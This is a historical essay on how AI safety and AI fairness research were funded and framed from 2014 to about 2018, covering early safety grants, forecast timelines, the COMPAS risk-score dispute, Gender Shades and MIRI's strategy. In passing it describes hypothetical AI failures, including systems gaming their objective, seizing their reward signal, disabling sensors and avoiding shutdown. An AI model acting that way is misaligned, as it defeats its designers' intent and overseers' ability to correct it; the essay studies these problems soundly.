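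The letter came with a longer list of research problems, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark later published as an article. They divided the problems into short-term and long-term priorities, with the same four headings for the computer science in both: verification, validity, security and control. Verification means proving that a system's behaviour meets certain requirements if its environment meets certain assumptions. Validity is about whether those are the right requirements. A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible could meet its requirement by emptying its container onto the floor and collecting the same dirt again. The long-term example of this kind of mistake is a powerful agent that takes control of its reward signal. Under control, the short-term example is a self-driving car that must hand the wheel back to a person, and the long-term one is a system that avoids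 being switched off.

This arrangement let researchers work on a distant danger without leaving their own fields. The short-term list covered unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, most of which were still future problems in 2015. Russell and colleagues mentioned that job losses might fall unevenly by race, class and gender, but they gave no heading to discrimination by software already making decisions about people, which other researchers were studying in the same years.

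For the long-term half, they argued that a chance of success in AI too big to ignore is enough to justify a modest investment, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. To show that confident dismissals are unsafe, they noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

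The insurance argument is right about the probability but leaves out a harder question, whether early research would help. A home insurer will pay after a fire and can set its prices from past fires. Research on a distant danger might not help at all, and nobody in 2015 could say how likely that was. Andrew Ng likewise doubted that anyone could work on the problem productively. Rutherford is also a convenient example, since AI researchers of the 1960s famously expected progress sooner than it came.

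### Who got the first grants

The businessman Elon Musk responded to the letter by giving $10 million for research. The call for proposals, the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), gave priority to work that would keep AI safe even if it became far more capable than existing systems. Applicants could study advanced AI directly or choose a near-term problem whose solution would probably be an important first step. The institute wanted to fund research that had gone without money because it was long-term or speculative, and it warned that good candidates for its grants would generally be poor candidates for the usual government funders.

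In the middle of 2015, the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced 37 grant winners, chosen from nearly 300 teams that had asked for almost $100 million. The winners would share about $7 million over up to three years. About $6 million came from Musk's gift. Open Philanthropy added the remaining $1,186,000 after its staff and an adviser, Dario Amodei, read the applications and concluded that good ones would otherwise go unfunded. Open Philanthropy, an offshoot of GiveWell, later became the largest private funder of AI safety and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. GiveWell reported that MIRI had revenue of $1.24 million in 2014 and that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about $1 million in 2013. Spread over three years, the new grants came to roughly as much per year as those two amounts combined.

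The largest award was $1.5 million for a centre on AI policy and strategy under Bostrom. Four conference and education grants came to about $449,000, or 6% of the total, well short of the 15% the institute had expected to spend on education. The other awards went to research projects. The institute's summaries of 31 of these projects fall roughly into the following groups.

| Main subject | Projects | Examples |
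|---|---|---|
| Systems in use or expected soon | 16 | Trading algorithms that destabilise markets; attacks on machine learning; robots that explain their decisions |
| Human-level, superintelligent or self-improving AI | 9 | Routes by which people might build superintelligence; forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive |
| Teaching machines human preferences or morals | 5 | Inferring what people want from choices that are often irrational |
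| Economics of full automation | 1 | Tax policy when most people have no work |

Only two of the 31 were on agent foundations in MIRI's sense. Ramana Kumar proposed to program a toy model of an agent that reasons about changing itself. Fallenstein's project covered corrigibility and several other problems from the agenda, and its summary compared them to the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the rocket equation in 1903, long before spaceflight. The equation relates a rocket's gain in speed to its exhaust speed and its mass with and without fuel. It holds for any rocket in ideal conditions, and MIRI wanted results about AI that were equally general. But MIRI had no equivalent of Newton's laws, which Tsiolkovsky could start from. Another winner, Bas Steunebrink, rejected the approach. He wrote that proofs about self-improving machines depended on unrealistic assumptions and ended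 up "not proving much at all", and he proposed to test such machines under pressure as they learned.

So a programme that gave priority to the long term mostly funded work on existing technology. One reason is that established academics proposed work close to what they already did, as the pivot penalty would suggest. André Platzer, for instance, wanted to extend his own verification tool, which had already helped to check an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The call also allowed near-term work that counted as a first step, and applicants could describe much ordinary robustness research that way. Not everyone addressed the distant future; Heather Roff, who studied autonomous weapons, called her subject "a pressing issue now".

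Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning was under-represented and offered an explanation based on grant size, not framing. The institute had advised finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance. Some strong applicants from leading institutions then withdrew, possibly because the grants were too small to justify a long application. Open Philanthropy also thought it fairly likely that some of the winning projects could have found money elsewhere, although the institute aimed to fund work that nobody else would. It still valued the programme for persuading mainstream academics to enter the field. The list of winners is clearer evidence that they entered the field than that they changed what they studied.

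One of the grants went to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who proposed to model the choice between working on near and distant problems. His summary gave an argument, opposite to MIRI's, that a long timeline is a reason to start with the nearest problems. If advanced AI is many years away, later researchers can still work on the problems it will raise, and there will probably be more researchers by then. Near-term problems have to be worked on now or not at all.

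### Twenty years as "urgent"

GiveWell raised the same concern in its August 2015 report. The largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, so by the time they were close, other people might do the important work and make early efforts redundant. GiveWell gave several reasons to begin anyway. Advanced AI might arrive sooner than expected, and a mature research field could take many years to grow. Some of the work would also help with nearer problems such as surveillance, weapons and unemployment, even if it did nothing for the distant ones.

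In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, went further in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and put the chance of it by 2036 at 10% or more. He called this view moderately robust, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. Open Philanthropy's later guide, *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, describes the estimate as more than 10%.

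Karnofsky looked at surveys first. In the one he trusted most, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do most human jobs by 2024, but he thought the respondents had mostly answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three young researchers, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three others, they drew up a list of the main things AI still couldn't do. The list was not especially long, and nothing on it clearly needed decades of trial and error. Deep learning had also recently had several successes. The best program's error rate on a standard image-recognition test had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players.

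Karnofsky acknowledged that the three advisers were close friends of his and that he could not publish most of the conversations, and he thought there was "no solid basis" for any such estimate. Ten years later, Ord's forecast gave close to even odds of a somewhat different kind of AI by the same date.

In a second post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky explained what the estimate meant for grants. He wrote that a philanthropist should regard a 20-year window as "urgent", because philanthropy often works by helping organisations and fields to grow, which takes a long time. If he had seen a negligible chance of transformative AI within 20 years, he would still have funded the subject, but with lower priority. In terms of slack, he was treating a new field's lead time as about 20 years.

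The shorter timeline also weakened Karnofsky's doubts about starting early. He had long suspected that early safety research would be useless because the AI that mattered would look nothing like existing systems, but transformative AI is more likely to resemble them if it arrives within 20 years. His argument favoured work on machine learning because the design of AI might not change much, whereas MIRI had looked for problems so general that the design wouldn't matter. Two people who agreed that AI was dangerous and that work should start immediately could therefore fund different research if one had a shorter timeline.

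He did not call for an emergency response. At first he committed mostly senior staff time, because he saw few projects ready for funding. He wrote that the risks did not apply to existing systems, that regulation would probably do harm, and that alarming media coverage had already made bad regulation more likely. His staff had asked to speak with 35 AI researchers and spoke with 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, though a few well-known researchers who might have been sceptical declined to talk. He also worried that his advisers and friends formed an echo chamber.

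In September 2016 Karnofsky wrote for Open Philanthropy that his views on AI risk and related subjects had changed "fairly dramatically" over several years, and that this had helped change how the organisation worked. In this case a funder moved its resources for the reason it gave, but that reason included progress in machine learning. Without deep learning, Karnofsky would probably have expected advanced AI to take longer and given the subject less priority.

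### Distant worries as present accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016, and on 24 June Karnofsky updated his post to link to it. His three advisers wrote it with Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. It covers accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of a machine learning system. They argued that extreme scenarios were unnecessary for a useful discussion of accidents and made it less precise. Their main example was an office cleaning robot, and several of its failures are small versions of problems that Soares and Fallenstein had described for superintelligence.

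| Problem | How the cleaning robot goes wrong | Closest problem in MIRI's agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean | How to make an agent prefer to have little impact on the world |
| Reward hacking | It switches off its camera so that it can't see any mess | Agents that seize control of what they observe |
| Scalable oversight | It can't ask a person about every object it finds, and throws away something valuable | Agents that ask their operators about unclear cases |
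| Safe exploration | It tries out a new way of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket | No close match |
| Distributional shift | It uses habits learned in one kind of building in another, where they are dangerous | The worry that good behaviour in tests may not last outside them |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reviewed earlier work on each of its five problems and suggested experiments that a laboratory could run on existing systems. A student could work on reward hacking without an opinion about superintelligence, and could find out within months whether an idea worked. The list left out logical uncertainty, decision theory and reasoning about smarter successors. It also left out corrigibility, although a robot that resists being switched off would have made a good sixth example.

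The new agenda departed less from earlier work than it seems. Russell and colleagues had already used the vacuum cleaner example and the idea of an agent that controls its own reward. In 2015 Amodei and Steinhardt had recommended research on changes of context to GiveWell, and Karnofsky's list of promising problems in May 2016 included agents that take over their rewards or have unreasonably far-reaching effects. The funder's priorities and the new agenda overlapped largely because the same people advised on both, so the overlap is weak evidence that these were the right problems.

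By July 2016 MIRI was also planning a second agenda, on advanced machine learning, to run alongside its 2014 agenda. To tell the two apart, it gave the 2014 agenda its present title, which includes the words "Agent Foundations". MIRI announced shorter timelines only the following year, which suggests that the success of machine learning drew researchers towards existing systems even when their timelines had not changed.

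## 2014 to 2020: research on harm already being done

In May 2016, a month before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described the accidents an imaginary cleaning robot might have, the investigative newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an article about risk scores that American courts were already using. The scores predict whether a defendant will commit another crime and help courts decide whom to set free. The reporters concluded that one popular score was biased against black people.

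A small group of researchers was already studying such problems. Computer scientists had held workshops on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT ML) since 2014, and legal scholars had begun to ask how anti-discrimination law applied to hiring algorithms. But they had little data on the courts. Sarah Desmarais, who co-wrote a 2013 review of 19 American risk scores, told ProPublica that she could find no substantial set of studies on whether such scores were racially biased.

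### What ProPublica counted

The score was COMPAS, made by Northpointe. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of everyone whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used COMPAS to decide whether to release defendants until their trial, so the reporters kept only the people assessed before trial. They matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica counted any score above 4 as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

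| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Higher-risk ratings that proved right | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| People who did not reoffend but had a higher-risk rating | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| People who reoffended but had a low-risk rating | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |

ProPublica based its case on the last two rows. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe pointed to the second row and considered the score unbiased because a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same thing whatever the defendant's race. It said the errors in the last two rows were a natural result of the two groups having different distributions of scores, and were of no practical use to people working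 in criminal justice.

That position is reasonable for a judge, who has to decide what a score means. A defendant who is not going to reoffend cares about the chance that the software will wrongly classify them as likely to. When ProPublica asked the statistician Andrew Gelman about the company's reply, he said the same system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

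Some criminologists thought ProPublica's story was wrong and also dangerous. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp applied the tests for bias that psychologists use on exams, and found that COMPAS passed. In the low-risk category, 29% of white and 35% of black defendants were arrested again. In the high-risk category, the figures were 73% and 75%. The researchers also objected that Northpointe had developed these scales for people on supervision after a conviction, while ProPublica had tested them on people awaiting trial. That objection applies at least as much to Broward County, which was using the scales on people awaiting trial.

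Flores and colleagues also used an emergency framing. They wrote that the United States had a once-in-a-generation chance to reverse mass incarceration, that risk scores could help, and that the country was losing this chance because of misinformation. Black Americans stood to gain most from reform because they were imprisoned at such high rates. Both sides agreed that the harm was happening now, but they disagreed about whether the software contributed to it.

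### Why both sides were right

Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell University, hoped to find a criminal risk score that would satisfy everyone. "We thought, can we fix it?" he said in ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. He and two colleagues downloaded ProPublica's data and found that they could not create such a score. By the end of 2016, four research groups had independently reached the same conclusion.

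The simplest version comes from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. It relates four quantities, each of which a researcher can measure separately for each group:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who do reoffend. Northpointe's idea of fairness was that PPV should be equal across groups.
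- The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of reoffenders who have a high-risk rating.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who do not reoffend but have a high-risk rating anyway. ProPublica objected that this differed by race.

The relationship between them is:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose half of the 1,000 people in group A reoffend, but only a fifth of the 1,000 people in group B do. Suppose also that, in both groups, 80% of the people a score flags as likely to reoffend do so (a PPV of 0.8), and the score flags 60% of those who reoffend (a TPR of 0.6).

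| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk rating (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| All high-risk ratings, if 80% are right | 375 | 150 |
| Wrong high-risk ratings | 75 | 30 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 75/500 = 15% | 30/800 = 3.75% |

People in group A who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be rated high-risk as those in the other group, although the score is equally reliable for both groups and identifies the same share of reoffenders in each. This can happen even if the software does not use race. Group A has more reoffenders, so identifying 60% of them produces more high-risk ratings, a fifth of which are wrong. Those wrong ratings are also spread among fewer people who would not have reoffended.

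The same formula shows that different base rates explain most of the gap ProPublica found in Broward County, though not quite all of it. COMPAS had a PPV of 63% and a TPR of 72% for black defendants. If both figures had been the same for white defendants, their false positive rate would have been 27%, still far below the 45% for black defendants. Some critics thought ProPublica should have counted only scores above 7 as high risk, but Chouldechova found a large gap at that cutoff too.

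Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result about scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions:

1. The score is calibrated within each group: of the people who score 0.7, 70% reoffend, whichever group they belong to.
2. People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
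3. People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Within a group, let *x* be the average score of people who reoffend and *y* the average score of people who don't. Calibration means that the group's average score equals its base rate *p*, so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*. Rearranging gives *p*/(1 − *p*) = *y*/(1 − *x*). The other two conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, so *p* must be the same too. The exception is a score that is never wrong, for which *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 and the division is impossible.

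Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can't all be met even approximately unless prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Getting rid of the software wouldn't help, because the theorem also applies to probabilities that a panel of judges writes down by hand.

So someone has to choose which kind of fairness to give up. Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. A higher-risk rating was then right 69% of the time for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, a gap that Northpointe could have called bias against white people. "You would have to treat people differently," she told ProPublica.

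### Four months from story to theorem

In this case emergency framing produced theory, though it is supposed to favour quick practical work. Kleinberg and colleagues posted their proof in September 2016, only four months after ProPublica's story. Their article and Chouldechova's both begin with COMPAS, and Chouldechova's uses the Broward County data.

It is less clear that the theory depended on the emergency. Scholars of standardised tests had found conflicts between ideas of fairness half a century earlier, and Chouldechova's formula follows from the definitions. With the workshops already running, someone would probably have rediscovered the conflict within a few years. But an earlier study with similar findings doesn't seem to have started a comparable argument. That 2006 study of 532 men on a work-release programme, from which ProPublica borrowed its method, found that another risk score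 wrongly rated 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, against 27.7% of white men. The 2016 case added a large public dataset, a company that defended itself in detail, and a national audience, and as a result several groups took up the same puzzle that summer.

Theoretical research on fairness also continued. In 2019, the topics that the US government's main funder of computer science wanted to support still included proofs that fairness criteria conflict. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) catalogued the many definitions of fairness and the assumptions behind them. It received money from a philanthropic fund that started the year after ProPublica's story.

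The courts changed much less. Broward County officials told ProPublica that they had changed nothing about how they used the scores. The Washington Post (2016) noted that Wisconsin's Supreme Court cited the controversy in a ruling that upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), a study of risk scores and Hispanic defendants, reports that more than 100 civil rights and legal groups later signed a joint statement of concern. Researchers developed the theory of this harm within months, but its use in courts depended on people who weren't researchers.

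### Gender Shades

Unlike the first case, the second involved little theory and had a fast practical result. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial software that labels photographs of faces as male or female. Companies could report good average accuracy, but the standard collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% in one and 86.2% in another). An average over those photographs would hide almost any problem with darker faces.

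Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru called the first three types lighter and the last three darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

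| Errors | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Splitting the results by sex alone or by skin tone alone would have understated the highest error rates. Face++ was most accurate on darker-skinned men, and IBM's product misclassified one in three darker-skinned women and one in 300 lighter-skinned men.

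The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs might explain the errors. They looked at the South African portraits alone, which were of comparable quality and included people of both skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in these portraits, but none of the men or lighter-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that the disparities "require urgent attention".

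In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the first audit's test in August 2018. All three companies in that audit had released new versions within seven months of it, and their error rates on darker women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The researchers also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, roughly the same error rates as the other three companies had a year earlier.

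This comparison is better evidence of cause than anything in the early history of AI safety. Face analysis was improving everywhere, and if general progress had been enough, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too. However, nobody had tested those two in 2017, so the comparison falls short of a controlled experiment, and they may have been catching up from a worse position. The photographs were also available for download, so a company could have tuned its product to them without improving its accuracy on darker-skinned women in general. Even so, a general trend is unlikely to explain why the gains were concentrated in the three companies that the first audit had embarrassed.

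### Who paid, and why

In January 2017 a group of donors announced the $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, nearly three times Elon Musk's 2015 gift for AI safety research. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, committed $10 million each. The Knight Foundation committed $5 million, and two smaller donors $1 million each. In Omidyar Network's announcement, *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), Hoffman said there was "an urgency to ensure that AI benefits society and minimizes harm", and complained that the data and code behind decisions about schools, health and criminal justice were largely invisible. Omidyar was impressed by how fast AI was developing and wanted people to consider ethics "from the earliest stages of design".

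Hoffman's reason is close to an emergency framing, while Omidyar's is about getting in early. Neither mentions COMPAS. Both men were responding at least partly to progress in machine learning, which had also motivated Karnofsky the year before. The money would therefore probably have come without ProPublica's reporting, although perhaps less of it would have gone to criminal justice, one of the fund's first three subjects along with the media and self-driving cars.

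MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* lists the first grants, which came later in 2017. Harvard and MIT received $5.9 million, or 78%. Seven other organisations shared $1.7 million:

- AI Now, a New York research group, would study bias, data collection and health care as AI entered existing institutions.
- Data & Society would send researchers to observe the human labour that keeps supposedly automatic systems running.
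- The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, would work on interpretability, and Access Now on guidelines for people's right to an explanation. Both projects had a deadline from outside AI, because the European Union's data protection law was due to take effect in 2018.
- Digital Asia Hub and ITS Rio would bring the debate to Asia and Latin America.
- FAT ML would host a conference on "concrete, technical approaches" to fairness, accountability and transparency.

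The first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, later called FAccT, took place in 2018, and its proceedings included Gender Shades. Other funders followed, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations between 2019 and 2023.

The largest public programme had a different justification. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, joined Amazon in 2019 to pay for work on fairness in AI. In its call for proposals, NSF (2019) gave little attention to people AI had harmed. It said the projects would enable "broadened acceptance of AI systems" and help the country profit from them. This justification treats unfairness mainly as an obstacle to selling the technology, so it fits neither the emergency framing nor the long-horizon one.

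NSF and Amazon planned to spend about $10 million each over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). Amazon had no say in choosing the winners, but grant holders had to attend an annual meeting in Seattle, its home city. The programme began in the same year that Raji and Buolamwini published Amazon's error rates. An NSF official told Nextgov that the agency had already been funding such research "for some time", so the programme was not simply a response to their audit. NSF has since archived the programme.

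### Measurable bias and slower questions

Some people in AI ethics argued that pressure to deal with present harms led the field to study bias that could be measured and fixed, at the expense of slower questions about who has power over these systems and whether anyone should use them. *The State of AI Ethics June 2020* (2020), a digest of recent work from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarised two related criticisms. The first was that fairness techniques address how results are distributed but neglect how people made the categories. The second was that supporters of deployed systems presented them as a quick fix for messy, complex problems.

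There is some evidence for this complaint. NSF required every project to show "computational innovation" and to have a lead researcher with expertise in computer science, which would have made it hard for a historian of policing to lead one. NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* said that using real data and systems would let companies apply the results "rapidly and efficiently". Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that accountability should include consent and redress, and that they had focused on neither. They also pointed out that police face recognition networks already included at least 117 million Americans, and that officers were more likely to stop African Americans and run face recognition searches on them. Making the software equally accurate for everyone would not change whom the police stopped.

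COMPAS is an even better example. The theorem takes each group's base rate of reoffending as given, but ProPublica could only count arrests. If police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects differences in policing, and even a perfectly calibrated score would include the same bias. No choice among the fairness definitions can correct this, and measuring the effect requires slow research on policing, with different data.

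The fairness researchers had a good reply: their mathematics had made the political question harder to avoid. After 2016, a company could no longer promise a fair score without saying in which sense it was fair, and to whom. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one definition over another, and Chouldechova wrote that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Measurement also led to changes that broader criticism had not, such as the new versions that Microsoft, IBM and Face++ released of their systems.

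Urgency is probably not the main reason for the technical slant, either. The fund whose donors talked about urgency also paid for Data & Society's fieldwork and for legal work in Brussels, while the programme that required computing research belonged partly to NSF's computing directorate, and its stated concern was public acceptance. Computer scientists also tend to propose computer science, just as the winners of the first AI safety grants had proposed work close to what they already did. Urgency may have mattered more to what happened after publication, because a company can release a new version in seven months, faster than a county can reform its police.

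In 2020, the Montreal digest also summarised an argument that debating robot rights for an "imaginary future" that might never arrive took attention, and perhaps resources, from people AI was already harming. By 2023, critics were making much the same argument about debates over human extinction.

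## 2017 to 2021: shorter forecasts and the turn to existing systems

While fairness researchers were testing face analysis products, people who worried about far more powerful AI were beginning to expect it sooner. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff had reconsidered their forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do anything a person can. On average, MIRI's researchers now thought AGI before 2035 moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier.

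The change was small. The researchers did not agree on a forecast, and collectively they still saw a medium-to-high chance that nobody would build AGI by 2035. But the 2014 agenda had given no date, and MIRI's supporters could now roughly guess how much time it thought there was.

Most of the evidence MIRI listed was about people and money. AI research was attracting talent and funding, groups working towards AGI were starting to look profitable, and leading laboratories such as DeepMind and OpenAI had made AGI their stated goal. The rest was about AlphaGo, which had gone from being unable to beat the weakest professional Go players to beating the best within a few months. Its developers had used fairly general methods and a lot of computing power, without needing a great new idea. MIRI concluded that matching human performance at other tasks might take fewer breakthroughs than it had thought.

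Money and talent are evidence of how hard people will try, not of how hard the problem is. Go also has exact rules, so a program can practise against itself millions of times, which isn't possible in most jobs. MIRI's conclusion has still held up better than the evidence it gave. Ord notes that the average AGI forecast on the prediction site Metaculus later fell from about 50 years away to about 5 in the space of five years.

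MIRI reasoned that if AGI came early, few important new developers would have time to appear, so its relationships with existing ones mattered more. It was already working on a project with DeepMind and was on good terms with OpenAI. In MIRI's view, shorter timelines also changed which research was likely to produce results in time and made AGI more likely to resemble the machine learning systems of 2017.

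### The chance of finishing too late

A calculation illustrates the second consequence. Let *v* be the value of a finished project and *S*(*T*) the chance that advanced AI has not arrived after *T* years. If the results are useless once it arrives, a project that takes *T* years has an expected value of *v* × *S*(*T*). Suppose a funder must choose between a 3-year project worth 1 and a 15-year project worth 4.

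| | 3-year project, worth 1 | 15-year project, worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long timeline: chance of finishing in time | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Long timeline: expected value | 0.95 | 2.4 |
| Short timeline: chance of finishing in time | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Short timeline: expected value | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The funder should switch from the slow project to the quick one, even though its opinion of each hasn't changed. The slow project is better as long as *S*(15) is more than a quarter of *S*(3), which means there is more than a 25% chance that AI won't arrive in the next twelve years if it hasn't arrived in the first three. That chance is 0.6/0.95, or 63%, on the long timeline and 0.1/0.7, or 14%, on the short one.

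A change as modest as MIRI's would reverse a choice like this only if the two projects had been almost tied. If the chance of having 15 years fell from 0.7 to 0.6, the slow project's expected value would fall from 2.8 to 2.4, still far above the quick project's.

In 2026, when forecasts were much shorter, Ord came to a similar conclusion about his own work. He had thought there was no time to write another book after *The Precipice* (2020), which was about existential risk. But a book takes about five years to have an effect, and he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a new book would keep about 80% of its expected value. He guessed that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

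Daniel Dewey, the officer in charge of Open Philanthropy's AI grants, said in his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) that a major test of any work was whether it would be useful if AGI arrived within about 20 years. His reason was that Open Philanthropy thought it could make the most difference if timelines were short. The same arithmetic, which leaves out this reason, makes the policy look strange. Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%. If the true figure was only a little above 10%, a 15-year project begun in 2017 would keep around nine-tenths of its value.

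### Preparing for the less likely case

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had won one of the first AI safety grants, had already built a model based on that reason. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), he compared safety work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with work aimed at AI that arrives in the five or so decades after that. Almost everyone thought the later period was much more likely. But, as in his grant summary, he expected later problems to have more researchers, so one extra researcher today would add less to the work on them.

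He assumed that nobody has much idea how hard the problem is, and that the chance of solving it therefore rises with the logarithm of the effort. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, and the value of one more researcher is proportional to 1 divided by the total. This gives:

value of work on "soon" / value of work on "later" = (*p*ₛ/*p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ/*n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ/*r*ₛ)

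- *p* is the probability of each case. The median guess for *p*ₛ/*p*ₗ was 0.22.
- *n* is how relevant work done now will turn out to be. People can see the near future better, and the median guess for *n*ₛ/*n*ₗ was 1.5.
- *r* is the total effort that each problem will eventually receive. The median guess for *r*ₗ/*r*ₛ was 10.

Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the unlikely case was worth about three times as much. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied five to eight guesses for each number. The guesses varied so much that using the lowest for every number gives a ratio of 0.12, while using the highest gives 153.

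Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that work done today attracts more work tomorrow, so that a field 1% larger now will always be 1% larger. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem, and the median guess was that they had done three times as much on "later" as on "soon". The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours "later" by about 50%. He thought the truth lay between the two models. He was fairly confident only that neither kind of work was hundreds of times better than the other, and he leaned weakly towards doing more for "soon".

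He also suspected that people would avoid such work for bad reasons. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance will almost certainly look foolish afterwards, even if the decision was right. But he also thought that if the work became too prominent and AI did not arrive when predicted, people might stop listening to warnings about the later danger.

Ord's 2014 essay had mostly favoured setting a direction and recruiting people before working directly on the problem. Cotton-Barratt accepted Ord's reasons but thought uncertainty about dates justified doing more of the direct work early. How much early work helps depends on whether the research is serial, in Ord's sense, or parallel, so that more people can finish it sooner. Suppose the 15-year project above has five stages of three years each. If the stages are serial, adding staff doesn't help on the short timeline.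 If five teams can work on them at once, the project takes three years and its expected value on the short timeline rises from 0.4 to 4 × 0.7 = 2.8.

The simple formula has other gaps. It treats an unfinished project as worthless, though a research programme may produce something useful in its fifth year. It gives a project the same value whatever kind of AI arrives, though AI that arrives sooner is more likely to resemble existing systems. It also assumes that the research does not affect when AI arrives, an assumption that worried MIRI a great deal.

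### MIRI in a hurry

From 2017 MIRI put much of its effort into new directions that involved building software to test its ideas. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, explained these directions to supporters in *2018 update* (Soares, 2018). He wrote that "haste is essential" and that many of his colleagues were alarmed by how fast machine learning was advancing.

The most ambitious direction was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted a method that people could understand from the start. Soares warned that it would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon, and that most outsiders would consider the research to be of academic interest only. The aim was what he called deconfusion, becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. For example, at ten he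 was baffled that eight plus infinity was still infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 had been. By twenty he no longer was, because he could learn the better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out.

Soares expected deconfusion to be serial, since people have to clear up some confusions before they can resolve others. But he thought the new work was easier to divide among people. MIRI had only known how to speed up its older research by finding a rare kind of mathematician, and now it could also use good software engineers. This was a sensible response to a shorter timeline because people could do part of the work in parallel.

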